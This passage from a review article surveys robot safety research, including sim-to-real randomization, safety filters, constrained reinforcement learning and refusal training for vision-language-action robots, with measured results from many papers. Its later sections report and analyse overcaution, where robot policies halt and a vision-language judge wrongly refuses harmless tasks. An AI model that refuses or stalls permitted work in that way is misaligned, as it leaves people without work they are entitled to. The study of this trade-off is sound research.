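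They trained one walking policy with each version and ran each policy ten times on the real robot, for seven seconds at the highest commanded speed. With the policy trained on the corrected motors, the robot traveled 1.64 m in the intended direction, compared with 1.12 m for the other policy, and turned 27 degrees away from its original heading, compared with 109 degrees. The other policy's shorter distance came mostly from veering off course, but could be mistaken for over-caution if distance were the only measure.

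Kovalev and colleagues write that randomization often makes policies conservative and less agile, but they trained both policies without it, so their experiment doesn't test this. It does show that a wrong motor model can slow a robot's progress even if nothing in its training encouraged caution. Like Lee, they suggest randomizing only narrowly around the identified values, but they haven't tested that either.

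In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) corrected the simulator without identifying its physical parameters. They trained policies to make a G1 humanoid copy human movements from video, then ran them on the real robot and recorded the commands and the resulting motion. When they replayed the commands in simulation, the simulated robot moved differently, so they trained a second network to adjust each command until the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. If the real motors were too weak for a jump, for example, the network would learn to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot could not make the jump either. They then retrained the original policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the real robot without the second network.

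The motors overheated during data collection, and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 movements.

Gao and colleagues compared the policy before and after this correction on two movements of the real robot. The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick. It fell from 159 to 112 mm for a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James, which the correction network had not trained on. They compared ASAP with conventional system identification only by moving policies from one simulator to another. On the hardest movements in the simulator Genesis, the error was 175 mm without any correction, 186 mm with identification and 129 mm with ASAP. These results favor ASAP, but they don't establish that identification would do as badly on the robot.

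Gao and colleagues write that randomization can lead to overly conservative policies that sacrifice agility. They cite earlier work for this claim and didn't test different randomization widths on hardware. Their original policies already included basic randomization, so the improvement on the robot shows what their method, ASAP, adds to randomization.

ASAP's closest test of randomization width was in simulation, where policies were retrained with random changes to the commands at strengths from 0.025 to 0.4. Strengths up to 0.2 reduced the tracking error compared with no retraining. None did as well as ASAP's own method, which used knowledge of where the simulator was wrong. This was probably because the mismatch was concentrated in certain joints, especially the ankles and knees, while the random changes affected all joints alike.

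### Policies that learn not to jump

Some caution develops in training before randomization has any effect. When Gao and colleagues trained a simulated G1 to jump, its early attempts usually failed, and it learned to stay on the ground because that avoided the penalties for a bad landing. This is the problem described earlier, in which a policy stops attempting a movement before it has learned to do it safely.

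They fixed it by changing when a training run ends. At first, the run ended only if the robot strayed 1.5 m from the movement it was copying, which gave it time to learn to balance. They gradually tightened this limit to 0.3 m, so the robot had to follow the movement more closely. They also started runs at random points in the movement, so the robot could practice landing before it had mastered the takeoff.

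Li and colleagues met the same problem with Cassie, which could earn part of its reward by holding a standing pose. They ended a run whenever the feet were too far from their target height, and found that without this rule the robot mostly stayed on the ground. Their schedule ran in the opposite order, starting with a strict limit on foot height and relaxing it later to give the robot more freedom. The two approaches may suit different problems, since the G1 had to learn to balance before it could jump, while Cassie needed an incentive to leave the ground at all.

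Cassie's tendency to stay on the ground was strongest at the start of training, and Li and colleagues randomized the physics only in the third and last stage, so narrowing the randomization would not have made Cassie jump. A developer whose robot does not leave the ground should therefore check whether it ever learned to jump in a simulator without randomization.

### Narrowing a policy on the real robot

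A developer can also keep the wide randomization and let the policy adjust after transfer. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues tried this on a KUKA robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). The arm used two joints to move its tip to one of four targets and had to hold it there without turning either joint to its limit. It earned more reward the closer the tip stayed to the target, and incurred a cost if either joint reached its limit.

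In simulation, they varied joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000 and added 20% noise to the readings. They estimated that the real arm had a stiffness of 10, a damping of 20 and at most 2% noise, so the simulator covered far more variation than the arm required. They then continued training on the real arm, one target at a time, for 100 attempts of up to ten seconds each.

Two mechanisms controlled this further training. In the first, the algorithm changed the policy only to reduce the cost if the cost was too high, and only to increase the reward if the cost was comfortably low. In between, it worked on both, removing the parts of each change that conflicted with the other. The second mechanism protected what the policy had learned in simulation. Before transfer, Josifovski and colleagues measured how strongly each network weight affected the policy's actions across the randomized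 simulations. During training on the real arm, they penalized changes to the most influential weights, so the policy adapted mainly through the others.

Josifovski and colleagues' policy was not cautious enough at some targets, where it reached the arm's joint limits despite the wide randomization. Training on the real arm did not let it speed up safely, which should have been possible if the policy had simply been too cautious. When they trained only for reward, the arm sped up but overshot the target and hit the joint limits. When they also trained for safety, it reached the limits less often, but approached some targets more slowly or kept away from them.

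Some of the later slowness was deliberate. Josifovski and colleagues set the cost limit during adaptation to a tenth of its value in simulation, and the arm kept away from a target close to the limit of its second joint. Only the full method improved the combined score for reward and safety across all four targets. A version without the protected weights did well on the target it was practicing but worse on the others.

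They also tested the method on grasping a 5 cm box. On the real arm, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. The reward, which measured progress toward the right grasping position at each step, rose 22%, from 0.126 to 0.154. The results are highly uncertain because they come from five training runs and a single box position, and the ranges for the two rewards overlap. The randomization was also much milder in this task, with at most 5% noise in the readings. The result is a promising sign that practice on the real robot can recover lost performance, but excessive randomization may have had little to do with the loss in this task.

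## Robots tested with and without safety constraints or filters

The most direct way to measure the effects of caution is to run the same robot on the same task with and without it, and count both the harm prevented and the work left undone. In the tests for *Agile But Safe*, He and colleagues' Go1 moved more slowly but collided less when they trained it under a constraint. Other hardware tests have had more varied results. In one, the slower robot did its task better. In another, a filter made a robot hand miss more goals but work longer before it dropped anything.

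### A penalty where simulators disagree

As and colleagues tested SPiDR, which adds cost where simulators disagree, on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1. At each training step, a group of simulators with different physics predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The disagreement is the variance of these predictions, added up over all the quantities that describe the state. The algorithm then trains the policy on a higher cost:

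adjusted cost = cost + pessimism weight × disagreement

The expected adjusted cost must stay within the original limit. If a gentle burst of throttle leaves all the simulated cars in nearly the same place, the penalty is close to zero. A hard burst scatters them, which raises the penalty even if none of the cars hits anything.

If the penalty is at least as large as any cost the simulator's errors could add, the policy will also stay within the limit on the real robot. The proof doesn't bound how much reward the policy may lose by avoiding places that are safe but uncertain, so only a hardware test can measure that loss.

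The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and faster collisions carried larger penalties. As and colleagues ran five trials per policy. SPiDR's policy kept the penalty on the real car within the limit. A policy trained with ordinary randomization far exceeded the limit, although it had stayed within it in simulation. SPiDR's policy was slower but earned more reward, because the other policy often overshot the target.

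The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. In ten trials per policy, SPiDR again stayed within the limit and ordinary randomization did not. Both policies earned less reward on the robot than in simulation, by similar amounts, so SPiDR's added pessimism did little harm to performance. But the commanded forward speed never exceeded 0.45 m/s, which is slow for a Go1 and easier for a cautious policy to match than a sprint.

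SPiDR also avoided excessive caution because As and colleagues tuned the pessimism weight on the real robots. They recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured cost comes close to the limit. If the starting weight is large enough, even the first run is safe. With this method, the balance between safety and speed depends on measurements from the real robot as well as on simulation.

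As and colleagues also tried training under a stricter limit. On the race car, even a limit of zero did not bring the real cost within the original limit, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero limit. They add that a stricter limit applies equally everywhere, so it can make a policy too cautious where the simulator is accurate. In a simulated version of the car task, policies still broke the limit after the researchers widened the randomization by quadrupling the range of the throttle setting.

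Pessimistic training doesn't always make a robot slow. As and colleagues also ran the Go1 with RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman (2024) that trains a policy on pessimistic estimates of its future results. The robot followed its commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trains in a single simulator without randomization. They used its default settings and did not try adding randomization, so it is unclear whether the pessimism itself helped or hurt. Still, developers shouldn't assume that if a policy trained this way fails, it will do so by standing still.

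Another option is to add a stage between the simulator and the real world. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the policy in a more accurate simulator before deployment, according to As and colleagues. That could reduce the need for pessimism, but such a simulator takes a lot of computing power to run.

### A filter that adjusts every action

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these hardware tests. The researchers trained a policy in simulation for a 16-joint LEAP robot hand to move an object to a requested position and orientation within its grasp, then ran it on the real hand without further training. The safety requirement was not to drop the object.

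Their filter is a second network, which they trained in simulation after fixing the task policy. At each step, the task policy proposes a movement for each joint and the filter adds a correction. As long as the hand holds the object, the filter earns

reward = 1 / (1 + w × average squared correction)

where w is an adjustable weight. A step without any correction earns 1. If the filter changes every joint's action by half of the maximum, the step earns 0.89 with w = 0.5 and 0.67 with w = 2. The rewards end when the object falls, so a correction is worthwhile if it keeps the object in the hand for long enough.

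A lower weight w therefore makes the filter intervene more, and at w = 0 corrections carry no penalty. The network takes w as an input and was trained on values from 0 to 2, so a developer can change how cautious the filter is without retraining it. Chuang and colleagues chose this design partly because making the task policy itself more cautious would take 28 hours or more of retraining per object, compared with about four hours for the filter. The filter has no information about the goal and is not rewarded for reaching it, so some loss of performance is expected.

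They set w to 0.5 and tested the hand with a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. For each object, they turned the wrist to six orientations and gave the hand 50 goals in a row at each orientation, with ten seconds per goal. One task policy, the *state policy*, received the object's position from a motion-capture system. The other, the *depth policy*, used only a depth camera on the wrist. They ran both policies with and without the filter, for a total of 4,800 goals in 13.3 hours, or 1,200 goals for each column of the table.

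| | State policy | State policy with filter | Depth policy | Depth policy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached within 2 cm and 23 degrees | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Goals reached within 1 cm and 11 degrees | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Drops | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Average time to first drop, up to 500 seconds | 334 s | 465 s | 228 s | 354 s |
| Goals reached before first drop, out of 50 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 |

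With the state policy, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the robot reached 44 fewer goals at the looser tolerance, nearly four for each drop prevented. That might be worthwhile for a fragile object such as a wineglass, but not for a rubber duck.

The success rate understates how much drops would matter for a robot working alone. After each drop, the researchers put the object back in the hand and continued with the next goal, so the robot lost little more than one goal. A robot working alone would lose every goal that followed. The filter improved performance when measured by goals reached before the first drop, with about 43 compared with 32 without it.

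Most of the added failures were timeouts. The state policy missed 58 goals without the filter, at most 16 of them because of drops. With the filter it missed 102, at most four of them because of drops. In the other 98 or more, either time ran out while the hand still held the object, or the object got stuck.

### Where the filter cost the most

The duck accounted for 29 of the 44 goals the state policy lost. Successes with the duck fell from 291 to 262 out of 300, while drops fell from 7 to 2. At the stricter tolerance, successes fell from 255 to 194. The filter also made its largest corrections with the duck, averaging 15% of the maximum action, compared with about 9% for the other objects. With the depth policy, the duck's successes fell from 264 to 233 and its drops from 12 to 2.

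The filter reduced success much more on hardware than in simulation, where the state policy's success with the duck fell only from 92.1% to 91.3%. The simulated hand dropped the duck more often, so the filter saved more goals there by preventing drops, but this explains only about three of the nine percentage points between the two losses. The rest may come from the filter itself transferring poorly to hardware, although the simulated and real tests also differed slightly in procedure.

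With the depth policy, the filter reduced wineglass drops only from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects fell from 37 to six. Chuang and colleagues found that the depth policy's estimates of the wineglass's position were sometimes far off on hardware, but not in simulation. The filter works from the same images, so it probably couldn't correct for these errors even if it were more cautious.

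In some further tests, the filter reduced performance without preventing any drops. In one, the hand had to hold a lightbulb at a goal and spin it, with 20 seconds per goal. With the palm up, the bulb averaged 1.24 turns without the filter and 0.74 with it. With the palm down, it averaged 0.63 and 0.36. The filter reduced rotation by about 40%, and the hand never dropped the bulb with or without it. Drops were also rare in the main test, and 50 goals per condition could have been too few to show a small benefit.

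They also gave the state policy harder goals, mostly outside its training range. Depending on the object, it reached 28 to 42 of 50 goals without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. The hand dropped only the wineglass, twice in each condition.

The filter was more useful when the arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated an object. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. But in three of the ten trials where the lightbulb was held high above the palm, the hand with the filter stopped rotating it. Counting only drops would record these trials as successes.

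In the last set of tests, an arm followed scripted movements while the hand picked up objects, turned them or screwed in a lightbulb. Chuang and colleagues used a milder filter here, with w = 1.5, and the robot still did worse with it in all three tasks:

| Task | Completed without filter | Completed with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wineglass and flip it over and back | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
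| Screw in a lightbulb until it lights up | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pick up a duck and place it upright | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Only the duck shows a difference of more than one trial, and Chuang and colleagues say the reasons are hard to identify. They note that picking up objects and screwing in a bulb are far outside the training data of the policy and filter. A filter's corrections are least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, even though these may seem to call for the most caution.

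### Filters that predict unavoidable failure

A *reachability* filter works out which situations lead to failure whatever the robot does next. The corridor robot is in such a situation if it is moving at 4 m/s, 2 m from the obstacle, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, because it needs 2.7 m to stop.

Chuang and colleagues compared two filters of this kind with their own in simulation, using the state policy and the duck. The first, a switching filter, leaves the policy's actions unchanged until it predicts a failure, then takes over completely. The second, a blending filter, moves the action toward a safer one as danger approaches.

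| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Chuang and colleagues' filter, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Blending, least cautious of three settings | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Blending, most cautious of three settings | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The blending filter reduced drops to nearly the same level, but it lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this is because a reachability filter has to predict a failure before it intervenes, and many drops came without warning after a barely visible change in a finger's movement. Their own filter makes small adjustments continuously.

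The filter's small effect on performance also depended on which training run Chuang and colleagues used. They trained three filters for each object and put the most successful one on the robot. In a separate simulated test, the same design reached only 80.4% of the duck's goals on average over three runs, so a developer who trains only one filter may get a considerably more cautious one.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a reachability filter that keeps a robot from spilling candy from an open bag, a failure that is hard to describe geometrically. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded 1,300 movements of a real Franka arm, including 150 demonstrations that spilled candy. They used these recordings to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera images will change after an action,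 and a second network that recognizes spills. The filter then learned from the world model's predictions which situations make a spill unavoidable and which actions best prevent one. On the robot, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and substitutes its own action if the result comes too close to an unavoidable spill.

They tested the filter with two policies that learned from human demonstrations. The stronger policy learned to lift the bag safely by the middle. It spilled one piece of candy in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The weaker policy learned to lift the bag by its closed end, because the demonstrators had sealed the opening. On an unsealed bag, it spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single piece.

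Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the filter is not overly conservative, and their result for the stronger policy supports this. But they counted only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag, so they would have missed any in which the filter kept the arm away from it. For the weaker policy they measured spills rather than completed lifts, and a filter that stopped the arm from raising the bag would also prevent spills.

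When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, slowed a sideways movement, and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. The filter wasn't cautious enough with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer than the Skittles bags in its training data, and the arm spilled both.

The hardware filter learned from real recordings, so the reality gap cannot explain its errors, but incomplete recordings can have a similar effect. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a situation as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

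Another of their simulations shows how abruptly a filter can become too cautious. An arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. A filter tested for comparison blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold. Halving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the number of runs in which the arm toppled a block from 14 to 11 out of 50, but increased the number of unfinished runs from two to 35. With their own filter, the arm toppled a block in ten runs and finished all 50. A developer who counted only accidents when tuning the threshold would choose 0.05, even though the arm left most runs unfinished at that setting.

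Mootz and colleagues found in simulation that a safety filter refused about half as many safe actions, and missed no more hazards, when they trained its compressed summary of the image to preserve information about danger.

Derajić's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, applied reachability to ground robots and drones. Computing which situations make a collision unavoidable takes too long to repeat for every new view of the surroundings, so a network learns the results in advance. The network learns only how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle to account for the robot's speed, direction and limited ability to turn. Because this amount can't be negative, an error can make the robot too cautious, or no more cautious than a simple distance check, but can't make an obstacle count as free space.

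In simulations and hardware tests on ground robots and drones, Derajić found that the learned methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric or hand-designed ones. The advantage was clearest when the robot planned only a short way ahead and when obstacles were moving. However, the robots may still have taken longer to finish their tasks than they would have with less caution.

### Braking along the planned path

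A filter's intervention can also cause the robot to fail its task later. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studied arms that learn from human demonstrations and work close to people. If a filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid someone, the arm may end up in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. The policy's next actions are then unpredictable, and the robot may fail the task even though the danger has passed.

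Their filter instead brakes the arm along the path the policy has planned. It joins the policy's next several actions into one path and repeatedly checks whether the arm could still stop safely along it, however the person moves within assumed speed limits. If the check fails, the arm slows down or stops on the path, then continues when it is safe. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not the arm's speed, so a pause doesn't give it inputs unlike its training data.

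In simulation, Römer and colleagues added a moving ball to three standard manipulation tasks and ran each task 100 times. The arm succeeded in 91% of runs without a filter, but in 4% with a filter based on a control barrier function, which turned the arm away from the ball. With a filter that braked the arm instead, it succeeded in 69% of runs, or 72% when gentle contact was allowed. They also tested a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. They report that braking raised task success in these tests by 37% over filters that turn the arm away.

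Pausing lets this arm finish the task, though a person watching it wait might call it over-cautious. The pause works because people and balls move out of the way. An arm that can only brake along its path would wait in front of a fixed obstacle until the trial timed out, much like the walking robot behind its row of boxes.

### Training the policy together with its filter

Chuang and colleagues fixed the hand's task policy before they trained the filter, so the policy could not learn to work around the corrections. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the policy and filter together. The policy proposes an action, the filter changes it if necessary, and the policy earns reward for the result. The reward contains no safety penalty, but the policy can still learn to choose routes on which the filter rarely intervenes, because interventions that delay the task lower its reward.

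In a simulated driving task, a policy trained with its safety filter earned a reward of 19.2, while one trained without the filter and given it only afterwards averaged 9.0. The second figure varied widely over three training runs, but the difference suggests that some of the performance lost to a filter comes from adding it to a policy that was trained without it.

In another simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to follow walking commands while keeping out of areas that represented people. It stayed out in 80.4% of runs without a filter and 99.95% with *FAITH*, which kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. A simpler filter that corrected only the walking command was equally safe at its strictest setting but kept just 86% of the reward. At a looser setting, the simpler filter was safe in 99.7% of runs and also kept 97%, so little of *FAITH*'s advantage remains if a developer can accept slightly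 more risk.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy and filter on a physical G1, with boxes in place of people. The robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the boxes after a light push, and fell away from them after a strong one. The researchers call these demonstrations qualitative and give no safety statistics for the hardware, so the 97% figure applies only to simulation.

### Hardware runs that are harder to interpret

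*Shield-Loco* (2026) tested a filter on a real Go2 walking among scattered objects. The filter predicts where the planned steps will lead and moves a foothold if the foot would land on something. All the hardware runs succeeded, which is good evidence that the robot did not freeze. But without matching unfiltered runs or the time each run took, the success count doesn't show how much the filter slowed the robot.

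*Shield-Loco* reports that the filter changed the planned steps less aggressively when it looked further ahead, because it could begin to steer around an object earlier. Looking further ahead also doubled the time for each calculation, from about 200 milliseconds to 400. A separate policy kept the robot stable between calculations, so the slower calculations did not make it fall, but the slower filter would be less suitable among moving obstacles.

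Failures during filtered runs may have causes other than the filter. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tested a filter on a humanoid that a human operator steered toward electrical switches. The robot completed ten of 12 attempts. In both incomplete attempts, the target had changed to the other switch partway through. In one of them, the tool came close to the switch but never fully touched it. According to the records, the filter was not changing the operator's command at the closest point, even though the miss looked like a filter keeping the robot away from its target.

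The filter intervened in 11 of the 12 attempts, and in one of the two test configurations it altered more than a quarter of the commands it checked, so it may have influenced the failed attempt earlier on. But without a record of each correction, a developer would probably have blamed the filter for the final gap and loosened a safety limit that was not in effect at that moment.

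## Refusal and halting in language-driven robots

Robots that follow verbal instructions can also be over-cautious by refusing harmless requests. A vision-language-action model that has learned not to hand a knife to a baby might also stop handing over toys. In the largest hardware test of refusal training, success on harmless tasks did not fall overall, although the test measured completed tasks rather than refusals. Filters that move the arm around obstacles have had more mixed results. Most vision-language-action models learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards in simulation, so they can hesitate even where there is no reality gap.

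### Matched safe and unsafe instructions

A robot that doesn't carry out a dangerous instruction may have refused it or may have lacked the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with pairs of tasks that require similar movements in the same scene. In one pair, the safe task is to place a power bank on a tray, and the unsafe task is to place it on a stove. If the robot completes the safe task but not the unsafe one, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

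To measure how far each simulated attempt progressed, they also recorded whether the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, whether the robot reached a position from which harm was imminent, and whether it completed the task. A robot that refuses stops before harm is imminent, while a clumsy one may get that far and then drop the object.

Before refusal training, they *fine-tuned* four existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) using only demonstrations of safe tasks. The models also got better at the unsafe tasks, so they weren't cautious enough at this stage. In simulation, one of them, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. In 61% of the unsafe runs, it reached a position from which harm was imminent.

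To teach refusal, Chen and colleagues automatically generated demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, starts the task, approaches the objects, and returns to its resting position before it can do harm. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. After training on this mix, π0 completed only 4% of the unsafe tasks in simulation and still completed 36% of the safe ones.

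This training could plausibly make the robot refuse harmless requests, because both kinds of demonstration can begin the same way and the robot can only use the objects or the wording to decide whether to continue. The remaining unsafe completions came mostly from pairs that were hard to tell apart, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned surface patterns. Such a model could also refuse a safe task that resembles an unsafe one.

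### Refusal training on a Franka arm

Chen and colleagues then ran two versions of π0 on a physical Franka arm, one trained only on safe demonstrations and the other also trained on refusals. Each of five task groups had two safe instructions and one unsafe one. Each version attempted each instruction 100 times, for 3,000 trials in total. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, and the researchers disconnected the power strip.

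| Task group, named after its hazard | Safe tasks completed, no refusal training | Safe tasks completed, refusal training | Hazards completed, no refusal training | Hazards completed, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
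| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training nearly eliminated completions of hazardous tasks and hardly changed the average success rate on safe tasks. But that average depends heavily on the cigarette group, where success on safe tasks rose by 18 points. Across the other four groups, it fell by about three points. That drop could easily be due to chance, as could the drops of six and seven points in the baby and valuables groups. The gain in the cigarette group may come from differences between the two training runs, since it is unclear why refusal training would make a robot better at a harmless task.

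These figures don't show how often the arm refused a safe task. An experimenter noted from video whether the arm had engaged with each task, but the reported hardware results include only completions. More than half of the safe trials failed with either version, and some of those failures could have been refusals rather than missed grasps or dropped objects. But frequent refusals are unlikely, because they would have had to replace other failures almost one for one.

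### A second model that can veto actions

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use a second model to stop it. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose vision-language model, the robot's instruction and a camera image, and asked whether the next step could cause harm. If the model answered yes, the robot would hold still. They tested this check on simulated scenes, and this time they counted refusals of safe tasks.

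The judge wrongly stopped 14% of safe tasks when it had both the image and the instruction, and 25% when it had only the instruction. It stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category, but failed to stop any of the tasks that would damage or throw away someone's property.

A stricter threshold would not fix this. In the published examples, the judge gave a risk score of 0.1 both to throwing away valuables and to placing a harmless object near an outlet, so a threshold low enough to stop the first would also stop the second.

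### Detours into unfamiliar positions

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed collisions rather than dangerous instructions by adding a safety filter called AEGIS to existing vision-language-action models. In AEGIS, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way. The system then finds that object in the camera image, measures it with depth cameras, and places one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper. A control barrier function changes each action only as much as needed to keep the two ellipsoids apart. AEGIS calculates its corrections from these measurements, whereas the filter on Chuang and colleagues' robot hand learned them.

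AEGIS can make the arm detour into positions that were rare in the model's training data, a problem that Römer and colleagues avoided by braking. For example, if the filter lifts the gripper over a tall object, the model may never bring it back down to the target. The filter may no longer be changing any actions by then, so the robot fails because it lacks the skill to continue from there. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend adding training data from such positions.

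In simulation, the benefits outweighed this problem on average. With π0.5, a successor to π0, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into positions where they hid the target. But in tasks that required two placements in a row, success fell from 54% to 46%.

*SafeDojo* (2026) reports a much worse result for AEGIS with another model, OpenVLA-OFT. In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 64% to about 82%, but cut task success from 52% to 32%. The two results probably differ because OpenVLA-OFT collided less often without the filter. The researchers had already trained it on collision-free demonstrations, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent but could still push the arm into unfamiliar positions.

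One of these tasks was to place a mug on a plate and a pudding next to it. OpenVLA-OFT avoided collisions in 86% of runs and succeeded in 38%. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in every run but never completed the task.

### Constraints and filters on real Franka arms

Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, but they present the results in a video and give no success rates. *SafeDojo* reports figures from hardware tests of several methods on five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, with a box in the robot's path. Each method had ten trials per task.

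All the methods started from OpenVLA-OFT. One used reinforcement learning only to increase task reward. SafeVLA, an earlier method, added a safety constraint. SafeDojo, the new method, applies such a constraint while the policy trains in a world model that generates video of what the robot's actions would do. The world model learned about collisions from simulation, and the real-robot data contained only collision-free demonstrations.

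| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with AEGIS | 9 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only | 18 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The fairest test of the constraint compares SafeVLA with the method trained for reward alone. SafeVLA completed about as many tasks, and more than twice as many without touching the box, so here the constraint made the robot safer without making it too cautious to work. SafeDojo reports its own runs of all the competing methods, with only ten trials per task, but the difference in safe completions is large.

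In simulation, however, the same constraint reduced performance on longer tasks. When the robot had to make two placements with obstacles near the target, SafeVLA succeeded in 38% of runs, compared with 49% for a policy trained on reward alone, and its runs lasted 14% longer. It also completed no more runs safely than the reward-only policy. A constraint that works well on short tasks may therefore be too strict for long ones.

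On the real arms, the robot failed 41 trials with AEGIS and 40 without it. *SafeDojo* describes some of the competing robots as becoming "overly conservative after safety filtering", but doesn't count how often this happened. Because the totals are so close, hesitation can't have added many failures overall, though it may have replaced some that had other causes.

### Following the planned path more loosely

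*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) investigated why a robot with a filter like AEGIS can avoid a collision and still not finish its task. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a cube among fixed obstacles. With a version of the filter that protected the arm as well as the gripper, it collided in 23% of runs, succeeded in 15%, and did neither in the other 62%.

Small corrections near the cube often spoiled the grasp, and large detours took the arm into positions the model couldn't recover from. When the obstacles moved, some runs had no collisions only because the robot failed before it met an obstacle.

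Zou and colleagues replaced the filter with a small second policy. The vision-language-action model still plans the next short stretch of movement, but the second policy chooses the actual movements based on that plan, the arm's position and the locations of nearby obstacles. In training, it earned reward for staying near the planned path but did not have to match the plan's timing, so it could wait for a moving obstacle to pass, or go around a fixed one, and then continue. In the cube task, the robot again collided in 23% of runs but succeeded in 52%.

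The second policy, trained entirely in simulation, transferred zero-shot to a UR7e robot arm that stacked objects and put them into a container. Each task had 15 trials per condition. With fixed or moving obstacles, the arm without the second policy collided in 73–100% of trials and succeeded in 0–20%. With the second policy, it collided in 20–40% and succeeded in 47–60%. Without obstacles, the second policy did not change the success rate.

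In these tests, caution learned in simulation did not make the real arm fail at harmless tasks. But the system used printed markers to locate the obstacles. A robot that has to recognize obstacles from ordinary images would sometimes misjudge them and might hesitate more.

The second policy depended on the plan. When Zou and colleagues trained it without one, the simulated robot collided in only 1.6% of runs with moving obstacles, but it never picked up the cube.

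### Halting in simulated tests

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed halting directly, but only in simulation. They fine-tuned eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them around clutter, moving obstacles and human hands. Many runs failed without a collision. Some arms halted too readily or swung back and forth until time ran out. Others reached a *kinematic deadlock*, a posture that left the joints little room to continue.

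Cui and colleagues describe these failures without counting them, but their other figures give an upper bound. When the arm had to avoid unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%, so at most 39% ended in halting or deadlock. The remaining 39% also includes runs in which the arm reached for the wrong object.

The paper's explanation is poor planning over long movements rather than learned caution, and two of its experiments support this. With the obstacles removed from one set of tasks, π0.5 moved directly to the target instead of repeating the detours in its training data. Increasing the number of careful demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 did not slow the robot down. Runs became about 2% shorter, and collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact layout of the scene still took about a quarter less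 time than π0.5 and succeeded in 87% of runs.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether two other models would refuse dangerous instructions. They didn't measure how often the models refused harmless instructions, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) produced over-caution, again in simulation, by changing the safety signal used in training. Its method trains the robot only for task reward while a reachability network predicts that the robot can still stay safe, and only for safety otherwise. The network normally learns from graded danger scores that a vision-language model gives to camera images.

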